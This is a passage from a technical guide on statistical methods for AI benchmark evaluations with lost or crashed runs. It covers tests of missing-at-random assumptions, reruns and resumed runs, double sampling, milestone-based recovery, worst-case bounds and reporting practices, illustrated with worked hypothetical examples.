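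The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use power analysis to choose the number of test items. For this test, the number of dropped runs matters more than the number of tasks. In the second row, the result depends almost entirely on 20 of the 400 tasks. Dropping more runs makes a gap easier to detect, but it also increases the bias that can go unnoticed (third row).

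These figures are based on the assumption that the gap between first attempts equals the gap between kept and dropped runs, which is true when whether a run is lost depends only on the task. With self-censoring, the real gap can be much larger, and so can the bias.

### Tests that reweight the log

Comparing two proportions gives the wrong answer in a staged evaluation, such as the earlier example where an evaluator finished most of the software repairs whose drafts passed and few of those whose drafts failed. Nabi and Bhattacharya turn the reweighting from that example into a formal test, the weighted likelihood-ratio test.

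Each finished repair keeps its weight $w$ from that example, one divided by the chance that the evaluator would continue with that kind of draft. The analyst then fits two models of whether a draft's verdict was readable. The null model gives every draft the same chance. The alternative lets the chance differ between repairs that work and repairs that don't. The statistic adds up how much better the alternative predicts what happened:

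$$
2\rho = 2\sum w \,\log\frac{\text{probability under the alternative}}{\text{probability under the null}}
$$

In the original example, 60% of repairs worked whether the verdict was readable or unreadable, so the two models give the same probabilities and the statistic is zero. In the other version, only 40 of the 100 finished repairs with unreadable verdicts worked. The null model then gives an 80% chance of a readable verdict, while the alternative gives 85.7% for repairs that worked and 72.7% for those that didn't. The statistic is 25.8, well above the 3.84 needed to reject the null at the 5% level.

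That figure overstates the evidence, because the weights make 540 finished repairs count as 1,000. An approximate correction for this gives a z of about 3.6, which is still decisive. In a less clear case, a bootstrap would be safer than the standard chi-square threshold. It repeats the whole analysis on tasks redrawn at random from the log.

With more stages, the procedure works backwards from the second-to-last indicator, which it tests using the last stage's continuation rates as weights. It then moves back one stage at a time and stops as soon as a test fails. Each earlier test can use only the tasks that remained through all later stages, so power declines as the procedure continues.

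Nabi and Bhattacharya simulated this with four variables, either binary or normally distributed, all of which could be missing. They generated 100 data sets at each sample size from 1,000 to 15,000 and set the share of complete records to 6%, 35% or 80%. Even with 6% complete records, the tests mostly accepted the staged model when it was true and rejected it when it was false. With 80% complete records, they almost never accepted a false model. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about small evaluations, because the smallest simulated data set had more than ten times as many rows as Terminal-Bench has tasks.

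For the crossed graph, where each condition's score affects whether the other is lost, they use an odds ratio. If the two losses are unrelated once the true scores are fixed, the number of tasks that lost both scores should equal the number that kept both, multiplied by the odds of losing each one. In the earlier grading example, this is how the analyst arrives at the prediction of 124:

| Condition 1, condition 2 | Tasks with both scores | Odds of losing score 1 | Odds of losing score 2 | Predicted tasks with neither |
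|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 288 | 0.1/0.9 | 0.2/0.8 | 8 |
| Success, failure | 80 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.2/0.8 | 20 |
| Failure, success | 36 | 0.1/0.9 | 0.6/0.4 | 6 |
| Failure, failure | 60 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.6/0.4 | 90 |

The odds ratio is the actual number of tasks with neither score, divided by this prediction. Under the crossed graph, it must be 1. Nearly three-quarters of the prediction comes from the 60 tasks in the last row, so a few more or fewer tasks there would noticeably change the result.

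In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 records, the estimated odds ratios centred on 1 when the two losses were unrelated and moved away from 1 when they were related. Nabi and Bhattacharya did not calculate rejection rates for this test, but they suggest bootstrapping confidence intervals.

The test that Morikawa and colleagues propose for their weaker condition fills in the missing values from a fitted model of the true scores, then compares the completed data with the model's predictions. A mismatch could mean that the condition is false or that the model is wrong.

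### Mixed models for task effects

A regression can handle repeated runs without reducing each task to one row. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies generalized linear mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. These mixed models include a separate difficulty for each question, treated as a random draw from a common distribution.

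To test for selective losses, an evaluator could add one term to such a model:

$$
\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = \alpha_s + u_i + \gamma L_i
$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the score of attempt $j$ at task $i$, $\alpha_s$ is the average level of the task's stratum, $u_i$ is the task's own deviation from that average, and $L_i$ is the share of attempts at the task that were lost. If losses are MAR within the stratum, $\gamma$ is zero. The test uses every scored run, and $u_i$ accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. However, it relies on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed, and it can still miss self-censoring.

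The NIST analysis also suggests that question writers' difficulty labels make poor strata. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the document, the labels in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Stratifying by such labels leaves large differences in difficulty within each stratum. Estimates of difficulty from other models' results would probably work better.

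Mixed models can also show where a test based on repeated attempts could detect selective losses. They split the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. The first attempt therefore predicts the second better on the table problems, so selective losses would be easier to detect there.

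### Software and public logs

The z test and the permutation test take a few lines of code in any statistics package. For larger graphs, Witte and colleagues provide an R package, micd, that tests conditional independence with test-wise deletion or multiple imputation. Nabi and Bhattacharya published the R code for their simulations. Nabi and colleagues point to many recent open-source packages for analysing graphical models, including tools for choosing between models. An analyst would still need to rearrange an evaluation log into one row per task and supply the graph.

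Suitable logs are harder to find than software. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench now release logs alongside their results, but these logs are useful for this test only if they include the runs that failed to produce a score. Terminal-Bench looks the most promising because its leaderboard logs are in a public repository, according to *Running Terminal-Bench* in the documentation for Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark.

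Harbor also has public pages that list repeated attempts at each task, with the reward and any exception in separate columns. One page shows five attempts by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at a statistics task. Three attempts timed out, but the success rate is 60%, which means three succeeded. Only two finished normally, so at least one success came from a run that timed out. On another page, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeds at a video task in a run that timed out after more than 35 minutes. An analyst who treated every exception as a lost run would discard these scores, which are valid if the target is success within the limit.

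The GitHub user simonw (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0 — Analysis*, loaded 10,947 results from 27 submissions into a database, an average of about 4.6 per task for each submission across 89 tasks. This average doesn't show whether some submissions planned fewer attempts or lost runs, so an analyst would need each submission's plan before setting R. Filtered data sets have the same problem, and Buchanan and colleagues would need to restore the 27% of runs they excluded to test for selective losses.

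Inspect's logs contain most of the data needed for a test, but automatic retries can hide lost runs. UK AISI notes that Inspect scores only the final attempt, so the evaluator should count earlier crashes separately, for example two for a task that succeeded on its third try.

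## What can be done when the log cannot settle the question?

If the log can't show how the lost runs would have ended, an evaluator can collect more data, use the data logged before each run was lost, or report a range instead of a single score. The self-censoring example is useful for testing these options because its true answer is known. Model A's true success rate on its 200 hard runs is 30%, but the log keeps 50 of the 60 successes and only 50 of the 140 failures, so the recorded rate is 50%.

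### Rerunning until a run finishes

Rerunning each lost run until one finishes gives every task a score, but every new attempt goes through the same selection as the first. Suppose that A's hard tasks are all equally difficult. A run that would succeed has a 5/6 chance of finishing, and a run that would fail has a 5/14 chance. Each attempt can then end in three ways:

| Result of one attempt | Chance |
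|---|---|
| Recorded success | 0.30 × 5/6 = 25% |
| Recorded failure | 0.70 × 5/14 = 25% |
| Lost | 50% |

Recorded successes and failures are equally likely on every attempt, so the score stays at 50% however many retries the evaluator makes. Retrying cuts the share of tasks without a score from 50% to 25% after one retry and 12.5% after two, but it does not reduce the error in the score.

In general, this kind of rerunning multiplies the odds of success on a task by the ratio of the two chances of finishing, here 7/3. A would score 21% on a task it solves 10% of the time, and 95% on one it solves 90% of the time.

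Comparing retried runs with the others, as UK AISI advises, would not reveal the problem, because both groups succeed 50% of the time.

Rerunning does correct for selection between tasks. In the earlier stratum of 1,000 tasks, the easier half lost 20% of their runs and the harder half lost 80%, but within each half a run's outcome did not affect whether it was lost. The complete-case score was 42%, while the true rate was 30%. Rerunning until every task has a score gives 30%, because the harder half regains its full weight. If retries are capped, part of the error remains, and the score is 39% after one retry and 34% after four.

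Zeng and colleagues rerun a task only after a documented infrastructure fault, which avoids the selection within tasks if the agent's behaviour did not help cause the fault.

### Resuming the interrupted run

If the evaluator saved the container and the conversation when a run stopped, the agent can continue from there with more memory or time. This can show how the lost run would have ended, which a new run can't. Ten of A's 100 lost hard runs would succeed if continued. Adding them to the 50 recorded successes gives the correct result, 60 out of 200.

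To validate their scoring, Zeng and colleagues graded and compared three continuations that began from the same state, including the files, the main agent's context and the states of its subagents.

A resumed run is useful only if it behaves as the uninterrupted run would have. An agent that sees an out-of-memory error may switch to a lighter approach, and background processes may not survive the interruption. Handing the work to a new agent is worse. Zeng and colleagues cite a paper by KC and Budathoki on the "rediscovery cost" when coding agents take over interrupted tasks. Resuming also does little for refusals, since the provider's filter would probably block the same request again.

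For timeouts, the evaluator can grade the work at the one-hour mark and let the run continue. A single run then gives one score for success within an hour and another for success with ample time, as long as the agent doesn't know about the one-hour limit.

### Following up a random sample

Resuming every lost run may be too expensive, particularly if the lost runs are the longest ones, but resuming a random sample of them is enough. Statisticians call this double sampling, and Mohan and Pearl mention it as a remedy when a graph shows that the quantity of interest cannot be recovered from the observed data.

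Hansen and Hurwitz introduced the idea of double sampling in 1946, and Frangakis and Rubin gave it that name in 2001. *Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness research* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) applies it to studies of weight-loss surgery. Many patients leave their health plan before the final weight measurement. Those with bad results might see doctors more often and so have more complete records, or they might leave to get care elsewhere, so even the direction of the bias is unclear. Researchers can settle this by telephoning some of the patients who left.

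The calculation uses the error identity's split between kept and dropped runs. Let $m$ be the share of runs lost, $k$ the success rate of the kept runs, and $f$ the success rate of the lost runs in the follow-up sample. Then, within a stratum,

$$t = (1-m)\,k + m\,f$$

Suppose the evaluator resumes 40 of A's 100 lost hard runs, chosen at random, and four succeed. Half of the hard runs were completed, with a 50% success rate, and the lost half has an estimated rate of 10%, so the estimated rate for all hard runs is 30%. If the evaluator also resumes all 10 lost easy runs and nine succeed, the estimated successes are 180 on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, which gives the true overall score of 60%.

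The evaluator can follow up different kinds of lost runs at different rates, in this example all of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) defines the chance of follow-up as a function of the recorded variables. An analyst who knows those chances can weight each resumed run by the inverse of its chance of follow-up, so each resumed hard run represents 2.5 lost hard runs.

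Following up lost runs to recover their outcomes relies on two conditions. Every kind of lost run must have some chance of follow-up, and within each stratum, whether a lost run is successfully followed up must be unrelated to how it would have ended. The second condition resembles missing at random (MAR), but it is easier to defend because the evaluator, not the agent, decides which runs to resume.

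A follow-up can also test the assumption that losses were MAR within the stratum, which no log could refute. If the assumption held, the resumed runs would succeed about as often as the kept ones. Here 10% of the resumed runs succeeded, compared with 50% of the kept ones, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance with this many runs (z = 4.4).

The sample doesn't have to be large. Sampling 40 of the 100 lost hard runs instead of resuming all of them adds a standard error of only about one point to A's overall score. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) considers the same trade-off for survey agencies, simulating follow-up samples of different sizes to find out whether a smaller one would save money without losing much accuracy.

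Some of the resumed runs may be lost again. Levis and colleagues warn of the same problem in telephone surveys, where a patient's willingness to answer may depend on the outcome. They are more confident in follow-up methods that don't need the patient's cooperation, such as reading medical charts. The closest equivalent for an evaluation is to have an expert read the transcript and the unfinished files, although this gives a judgement about how the run would have ended, not an observed result.

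The evaluator can also report how much the second round of losses could change the score. Suppose four of the 40 resumed runs succeed, 32 fail and four crash again. Without those crashes, the sample's success rate would have been between 10%, if all four runs had failed, and 20%, if all four had succeeded. A's overall score is then between 60% and 62.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

Starting the follow-up runs from scratch would give the wrong answer in this example. With ample memory, fresh runs on the hard tasks succeed 30% of the time, even on tasks that lost their first run. Using 30% for $f$ gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%, which is too high because the lost runs would have succeeded less often than fresh runs on the same tasks, even though those tasks were not unusually hard. If the evaluator can only start again, it is better to draw a random sample from all the tasks, use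 limits loose enough that no run is lost, and base the score on the new runs alone. The extended-time runs on Terminal-Bench measured success with ample time in roughly this way.

### What survey callbacks have in common with retries

Survey interviewers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1940s. They repeatedly call people who don't respond, as many as 30 times in the 2018 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, and record how many calls each person needed. *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (Miao, Li and Sun, 2021) shows how to use those records when people's answers affect whether they respond.

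Unlike the result of a rerun, a person's answer stays the same from one call to the next. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, and 300 would answer yes and 700 would answer no. Suppose also that they respond to each call at the same rates as A's runs finish, 5/6 for people who would answer yes and 5/14 for people who would answer no.

| Attempts allowed | Success rate from fresh reruns | Share of yes answers from callbacks |
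|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 50% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 30.3% |

The survey's estimate approaches the true value because further calls eventually reach the people who remain, most of whom would say no. A fresh rerun instead replaces the failing run with a new one that may succeed.

Survey researchers sometimes stop early and assume that the people they never reached resemble the last ones to respond, an idea known as the continuum of resistance. In this example, making that assumption after two calls would give an estimate of 35%, which is closer to the truth than 41.5% but still too high. Miao and colleagues describe the evidence for the assumption as conflicting. The assumption would not help at all with reruns, because late scores look just like early ones.

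Two calls can be enough if we assume instead that each group's response rate is the same on both calls. The first call reaches 250 people who say yes and 250 who say no, and the second reaches about 42 and 161 of those the first missed. Under this assumption, the fall from 250 to 42 means that each call misses one-sixth of the yes group members it tries to reach. The first 250 are then five-sixths of the yes group, so the whole group has 300 people. The same calculation gives 700 for the no group.

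Miao and colleagues make a weaker assumption than equal response rates. Without any restriction, two calls give four equations for five unknowns: the share of yes answers, and the response rate of each group on each call. Their assumption, called stableness of resistance, supplies a fifth equation. Overall response can rise or fall between the calls, but the odds ratio between a person's answer and responding must stay the same. This assumption can't be tested with any data. They consider it plausible if people stay silent because of a stigma that doesn't change, or if the calls are close together.

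How well these assumptions carry over depends on what the evaluator repeats:

| Assumption | Fresh rerun | Resumed run | Grading the same output again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is the same on every attempt | Only if the model almost always solves the task or almost always fails it | Roughly, if the interruption changes nothing | Yes |
| The outcome affects losses equally strongly on the first two attempts | Plausible if the limits stay the same | Doubtful if the limits change | Plausible with the same grader and prompt |
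| Every kind of run has some chance of being recorded each time | Not if a filter always blocks the task | Not if a filter always blocks the request | Not if the grader can never handle some outputs |

Callback methods therefore suit unreadable grader verdicts best. The agent's output is fixed, and the evaluator can ask the grader about it several times.

Short questions answered at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random, have nearly fixed outcomes. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models each question at least 30 times in *GYROval*, a test of the cultural values that language models express. The typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. But 38 combinations of model and question produced no usable answer in any of 30 attempts, so more retries would probably not have helped.

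### Using partial progress

An evaluator who can't collect new data may still learn something from how far each lost run got. A self-censored score can sometimes be recovered using a fully recorded variable that is linked to the losses only through the score. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey in which people's income, high or low, affects whether they report it, but everyone's work experience is on record.

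In an evaluation, a milestone that the log records before any run is lost can play the part of work experience. For a software repair, it might be whether the agent reproduced the bug within its first ten requests. Suppose that A's hard runs look like this:

| Hard runs | Number | Reached the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, succeeded | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Kept, failed | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Lost | 100 | 26 (26%) |
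| All | 200 | 76 (38%) |

Let M be 1 if a run reached the milestone, and let $t$ be the true success rate. The overall milestone rate is an average of the rates among successes and failures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(M=1) &= P(M=1 \mid Y=1)\,t + P(M=1 \mid Y=0)\,(1-t) \\
&= P(M=1 \mid Y=1, R=1)\,t + P(M=1 \mid Y=0, R=1)\,(1-t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is true of any data. The second replaces the milestone rates among all successes and failures with those among the kept ones. This requires $M \perp R \mid Y$, meaning that among runs with the same outcome, the milestone is unrelated to being lost. Every number except $t$ is now in the log:

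$$
0.38 = 0.80\,t + 0.20\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{0.38-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = 30\%
$$

Mohan and Pearl write the same equations as a matrix, which also works for scores with more than two values:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ 0.38 \end{pmatrix} =
\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1-t \\ t \end{pmatrix}
$$

The left side has the share of all runs that missed the milestone and the share that reached it. The matrix has the same two shares for kept failures in one column and for kept successes in the other. The analyst solves for $t$ by inverting the matrix, which is possible only if the two columns differ. A milestone that successes and failures reach equally often contains no information about the lost runs.

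Even an informative milestone gives a noisy estimate. With 200 runs, the standard error here is about 6 points, twice what it would be if every run had a score. With a less informative milestone, reached by 60% of the kept successes and 40% of the kept failures, the standard error would be about 20 points.

The method depends on failing runs being equally likely to crash whether or not they reached the milestone. This could easily be false. Reproducing a bug may require installing the whole project, which uses memory, so failing runs that reached the milestone may crash more often. If only five of the 50 kept failures had reached it, the formula would give (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 40%. That is better than 50% but still ten points too high, and nothing in the log would show the error.

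Agents that are completely stuck may instead crash more often than those that narrowly fail, in which case too many of the kept failures would have reached the milestone. If 22 of the 50 kept failures had reached it, the formula would give (0.38 − 0.44)/(0.80 − 0.44), or −17%. A success rate can't be negative or above 100%, so either result would mean the assumption is wrong, unless sampling error explains it.

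A stricter check is to compare the estimated success rate on the hard runs with the log. A quarter of these runs are recorded as successes and a quarter as failures, so any estimate below 25% or above 75% contradicts the log. Measuring progress at three levels instead of two adds another check, because it gives two independent equations for the one unknown. If they give clearly different answers, the assumption is false.

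The milestone has to come early enough that every run could reach it. This method can't be used for refusals where a filter blocks the run before any output, because there is no partial progress to record.

### Bounding the score

Even without any assumption about the lost runs, the log bounds the true score. The lower bound counts every lost run as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. In the self-censoring example, model A has 221 recorded successes and 110 lost runs out of 400, while model B has 228 recorded successes and 20 lost runs.

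| | All lost runs fail | All lost runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 221/400 = 55.25% | 331/400 = 82.75% |
| Model B | 228/400 = 57% | 248/400 = 62% |
| A minus B | 55.25 − 62 = −6.75 points | 82.75 − 57 = 25.75 points |

The last row combines the worst case for A with the best case for B, and the best case for A with the worst case for B. The true difference is zero, so the evaluator would be right to report that the log doesn't show which model is better.

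The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of runs lost, here 27.5 points for A and 5 for B. More runs would reduce the sampling error, which is additional, but would not narrow this gap. The bounds are most useful when losses are small. If each model loses 1% of its runs, the bounds are enough to rank any two models whose recorded successes, as a share of all runs started, differ by more than one percentage point.

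When more runs are lost, the bounds at least show how much of a published score depends on an assumption. Claude Fable 5's underlying ability on the MedQA questions could be anywhere from 79.7% to 97.2%, and its complete-case score of 96.6% is almost at the top of that range.

A mild assumption can narrow the bounds. Suppose the evaluator assumes that lost runs would have succeeded no more often than kept runs in the same stratum, because agents tend to crash when stuck. A's score is then at most 70% and B's at most 60%, and the difference lies between −4.75 and 13 points. This still doesn't settle the ranking, and the assumption would be wrong for a filter that stops runs when they are close to success.

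### Between the extremes

A's lost runs probably would not all have succeeded. Sensitivity analysis calculates the score under a range of less extreme assumptions, so readers can decide which they find believable. A convenient scale for these assumptions is the odds ratio, which is the odds of success in kept runs divided by the odds in lost runs. Half of A's kept hard runs succeeded, so their odds are 1. If the odds ratio is 4, the lost runs would have had odds of 1 to 4, or a success rate of 20%.

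| Odds of success in kept hard runs, relative to lost ones | Success rate of lost hard runs | A's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 70.0% |
| 2 times | 33% | 65.8% |
| 4 times | 20% | 62.5% |
| 9 times | 10% | 60.0% |
| All lost hard runs fail | 0% | 57.5% |

The table assumes that A's 10 lost easy runs would have succeeded 90% of the time, as the kept ones did. The top row is the MAR estimate, and the true ratio in this example is nine.

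The most useful number is the ratio at which the conclusion changes. If B's few losses are MAR, B scores 60% and A leads at any ratio below nine. If all of B's lost runs would have succeeded, B would score 62% and A would still lead at any ratio below about 4.6. A reader who thinks crashed runs are only slightly worse than the rest can therefore conclude that A is better, but a reader who has found from the transcripts that nearly all the crashed agents were hopelessly stuck cannot.

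Analysts can't tell from the data which ratio is right. Miao and colleagues note that analysts could recover the true distribution if they knew exactly how the outcome affects missingness. Because analysts seldom know this, Miao and colleagues say they should use such calculations only for sensitivity analysis. Levis and colleagues find sensitivity analyses often unsatisfying because they may not lead to a definite conclusion, which is part of their case for double sampling.

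The two methods work well together. If four of 40 resumed hard runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of the lost hard runs is about 4% to 23%. That narrows the range for A's score from 12.5 points in the sensitivity table to about five points (58.5% to 63%).

### Bounds and variants in published evaluations

*JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds to account for refusals. It tests whether a model acting as a grader gives the same verdict when the instruction is reworded, and the model's score is the share of pairs with matching verdicts. On the relevance task, which uses COVID-19 documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals left 130 of 500 pairs without a known result, so its score lies between 0.486 and 0.746. The bounds differ by 0.26, which is the share of pairs with unknown results.

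Dropping the refused pairs would have been hard to justify because the rewording can change whether the model answers. The comparison of harness versions has the same collider problem. *JudgeSense* reports the bounds instead of a single figure, which would rest on "an assumption nobody can check".

The study also compared three Anthropic models on only the 187 of 250 relevance items that all three had answered under both wordings. This restriction hardly changed how much rewording lowered each model's performance. That is some evidence that the differences between the models didn't come from their answering different items, but it doesn't show how Sonnet would have graded the items it refused.

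*GYROval* repeats its analysis in 48 variants. Didenko and colleagues tested whether models keep the same ranking when the topic, the model's role, the language or the temperature changes. About 1.8% of the English answers were unusable, nearly all because they were blank or unreadable. Some variants drop these answers, and others replace them with the model's most common answer to the same question. The variants also differ in how they treat a duplicated question, how they average the answers, and whether they exclude questions with fewer than five usable answers.

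Replacing the unusable answers changed the agreement between the rankings by at most 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is reassuring about the analysts' choices, but less so about the missing answers. Both treatments assume that lost answers would have resembled the recorded ones, and no variant assumes that they would have differed. Replacement was also impossible where a model had given no usable answer to a question. There were 38 such cases with 30 attempts each, which make up 1,140 of the 2,658 unusable English answers. The remaining 1,518 match the number that Didenko and colleagues replaced. The check therefore leaves out 43% of the losses, including the most systematic ones.

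Worst-case bounds would have covered the missing answers. YandexGPT has no usable answer to 11 of the 225 questions, so these questions alone could throw its average off by as much as 4.9 points. That could change its position among closely ranked models, but would hardly affect a comparison between the top and bottom of the ranking.

### What readers need in order to check a score

Readers can do most of these calculations themselves if the evaluator publishes the number of runs started, scored and lost for every model and condition, with the losses divided by reason and by task.

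| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Runs started, scored and successful, for each model and condition | Calculate the complete-case score, the score with losses as zero, and worst-case bounds |
| The same counts for each task, with its stratum | Reweight the strata, and compare models on the same tasks |
| The reason for each loss | Choose a different target quantity, for example by counting timeouts as failures but not outages |
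| Every attempt, including those that a rerun replaced | Test whether losses are MAR within a stratum, and find out how much the score depends on retries |
| Early milestones for all runs, including lost ones | Apply the matrix method |
| Which lost runs were followed up, how they were chosen, and their results | Estimate the success rate of the other lost runs |

Providers label refusals differently. *JudgeSense* found that Anthropic uses "refusal", services compatible with OpenAI's interface use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". Software that recognises only one of these would report no refusals for the other providers. *JudgeSense* therefore keeps the original label for every request.

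Combining different reasons for failure can also misrepresent what went wrong. Of the 1,000 requests sent to Sonnet on the relevance task, 249 ended in a refusal and 168 in an answer that the software couldn't read. Counting both as failures to follow the answer format would give a failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the 751 requests the model attempted.

Zeng and colleagues require any average based on incomplete data to be reported with the number of tasks and runs it includes. Their paired comparisons include only pairs in which both runs have a valid score, so readers also need to know how many pairs were excluded and which of the two runs was missing. An evaluator who can't release transcripts, for example because the tasks must stay secret, can still publish these counts under anonymous task numbers.
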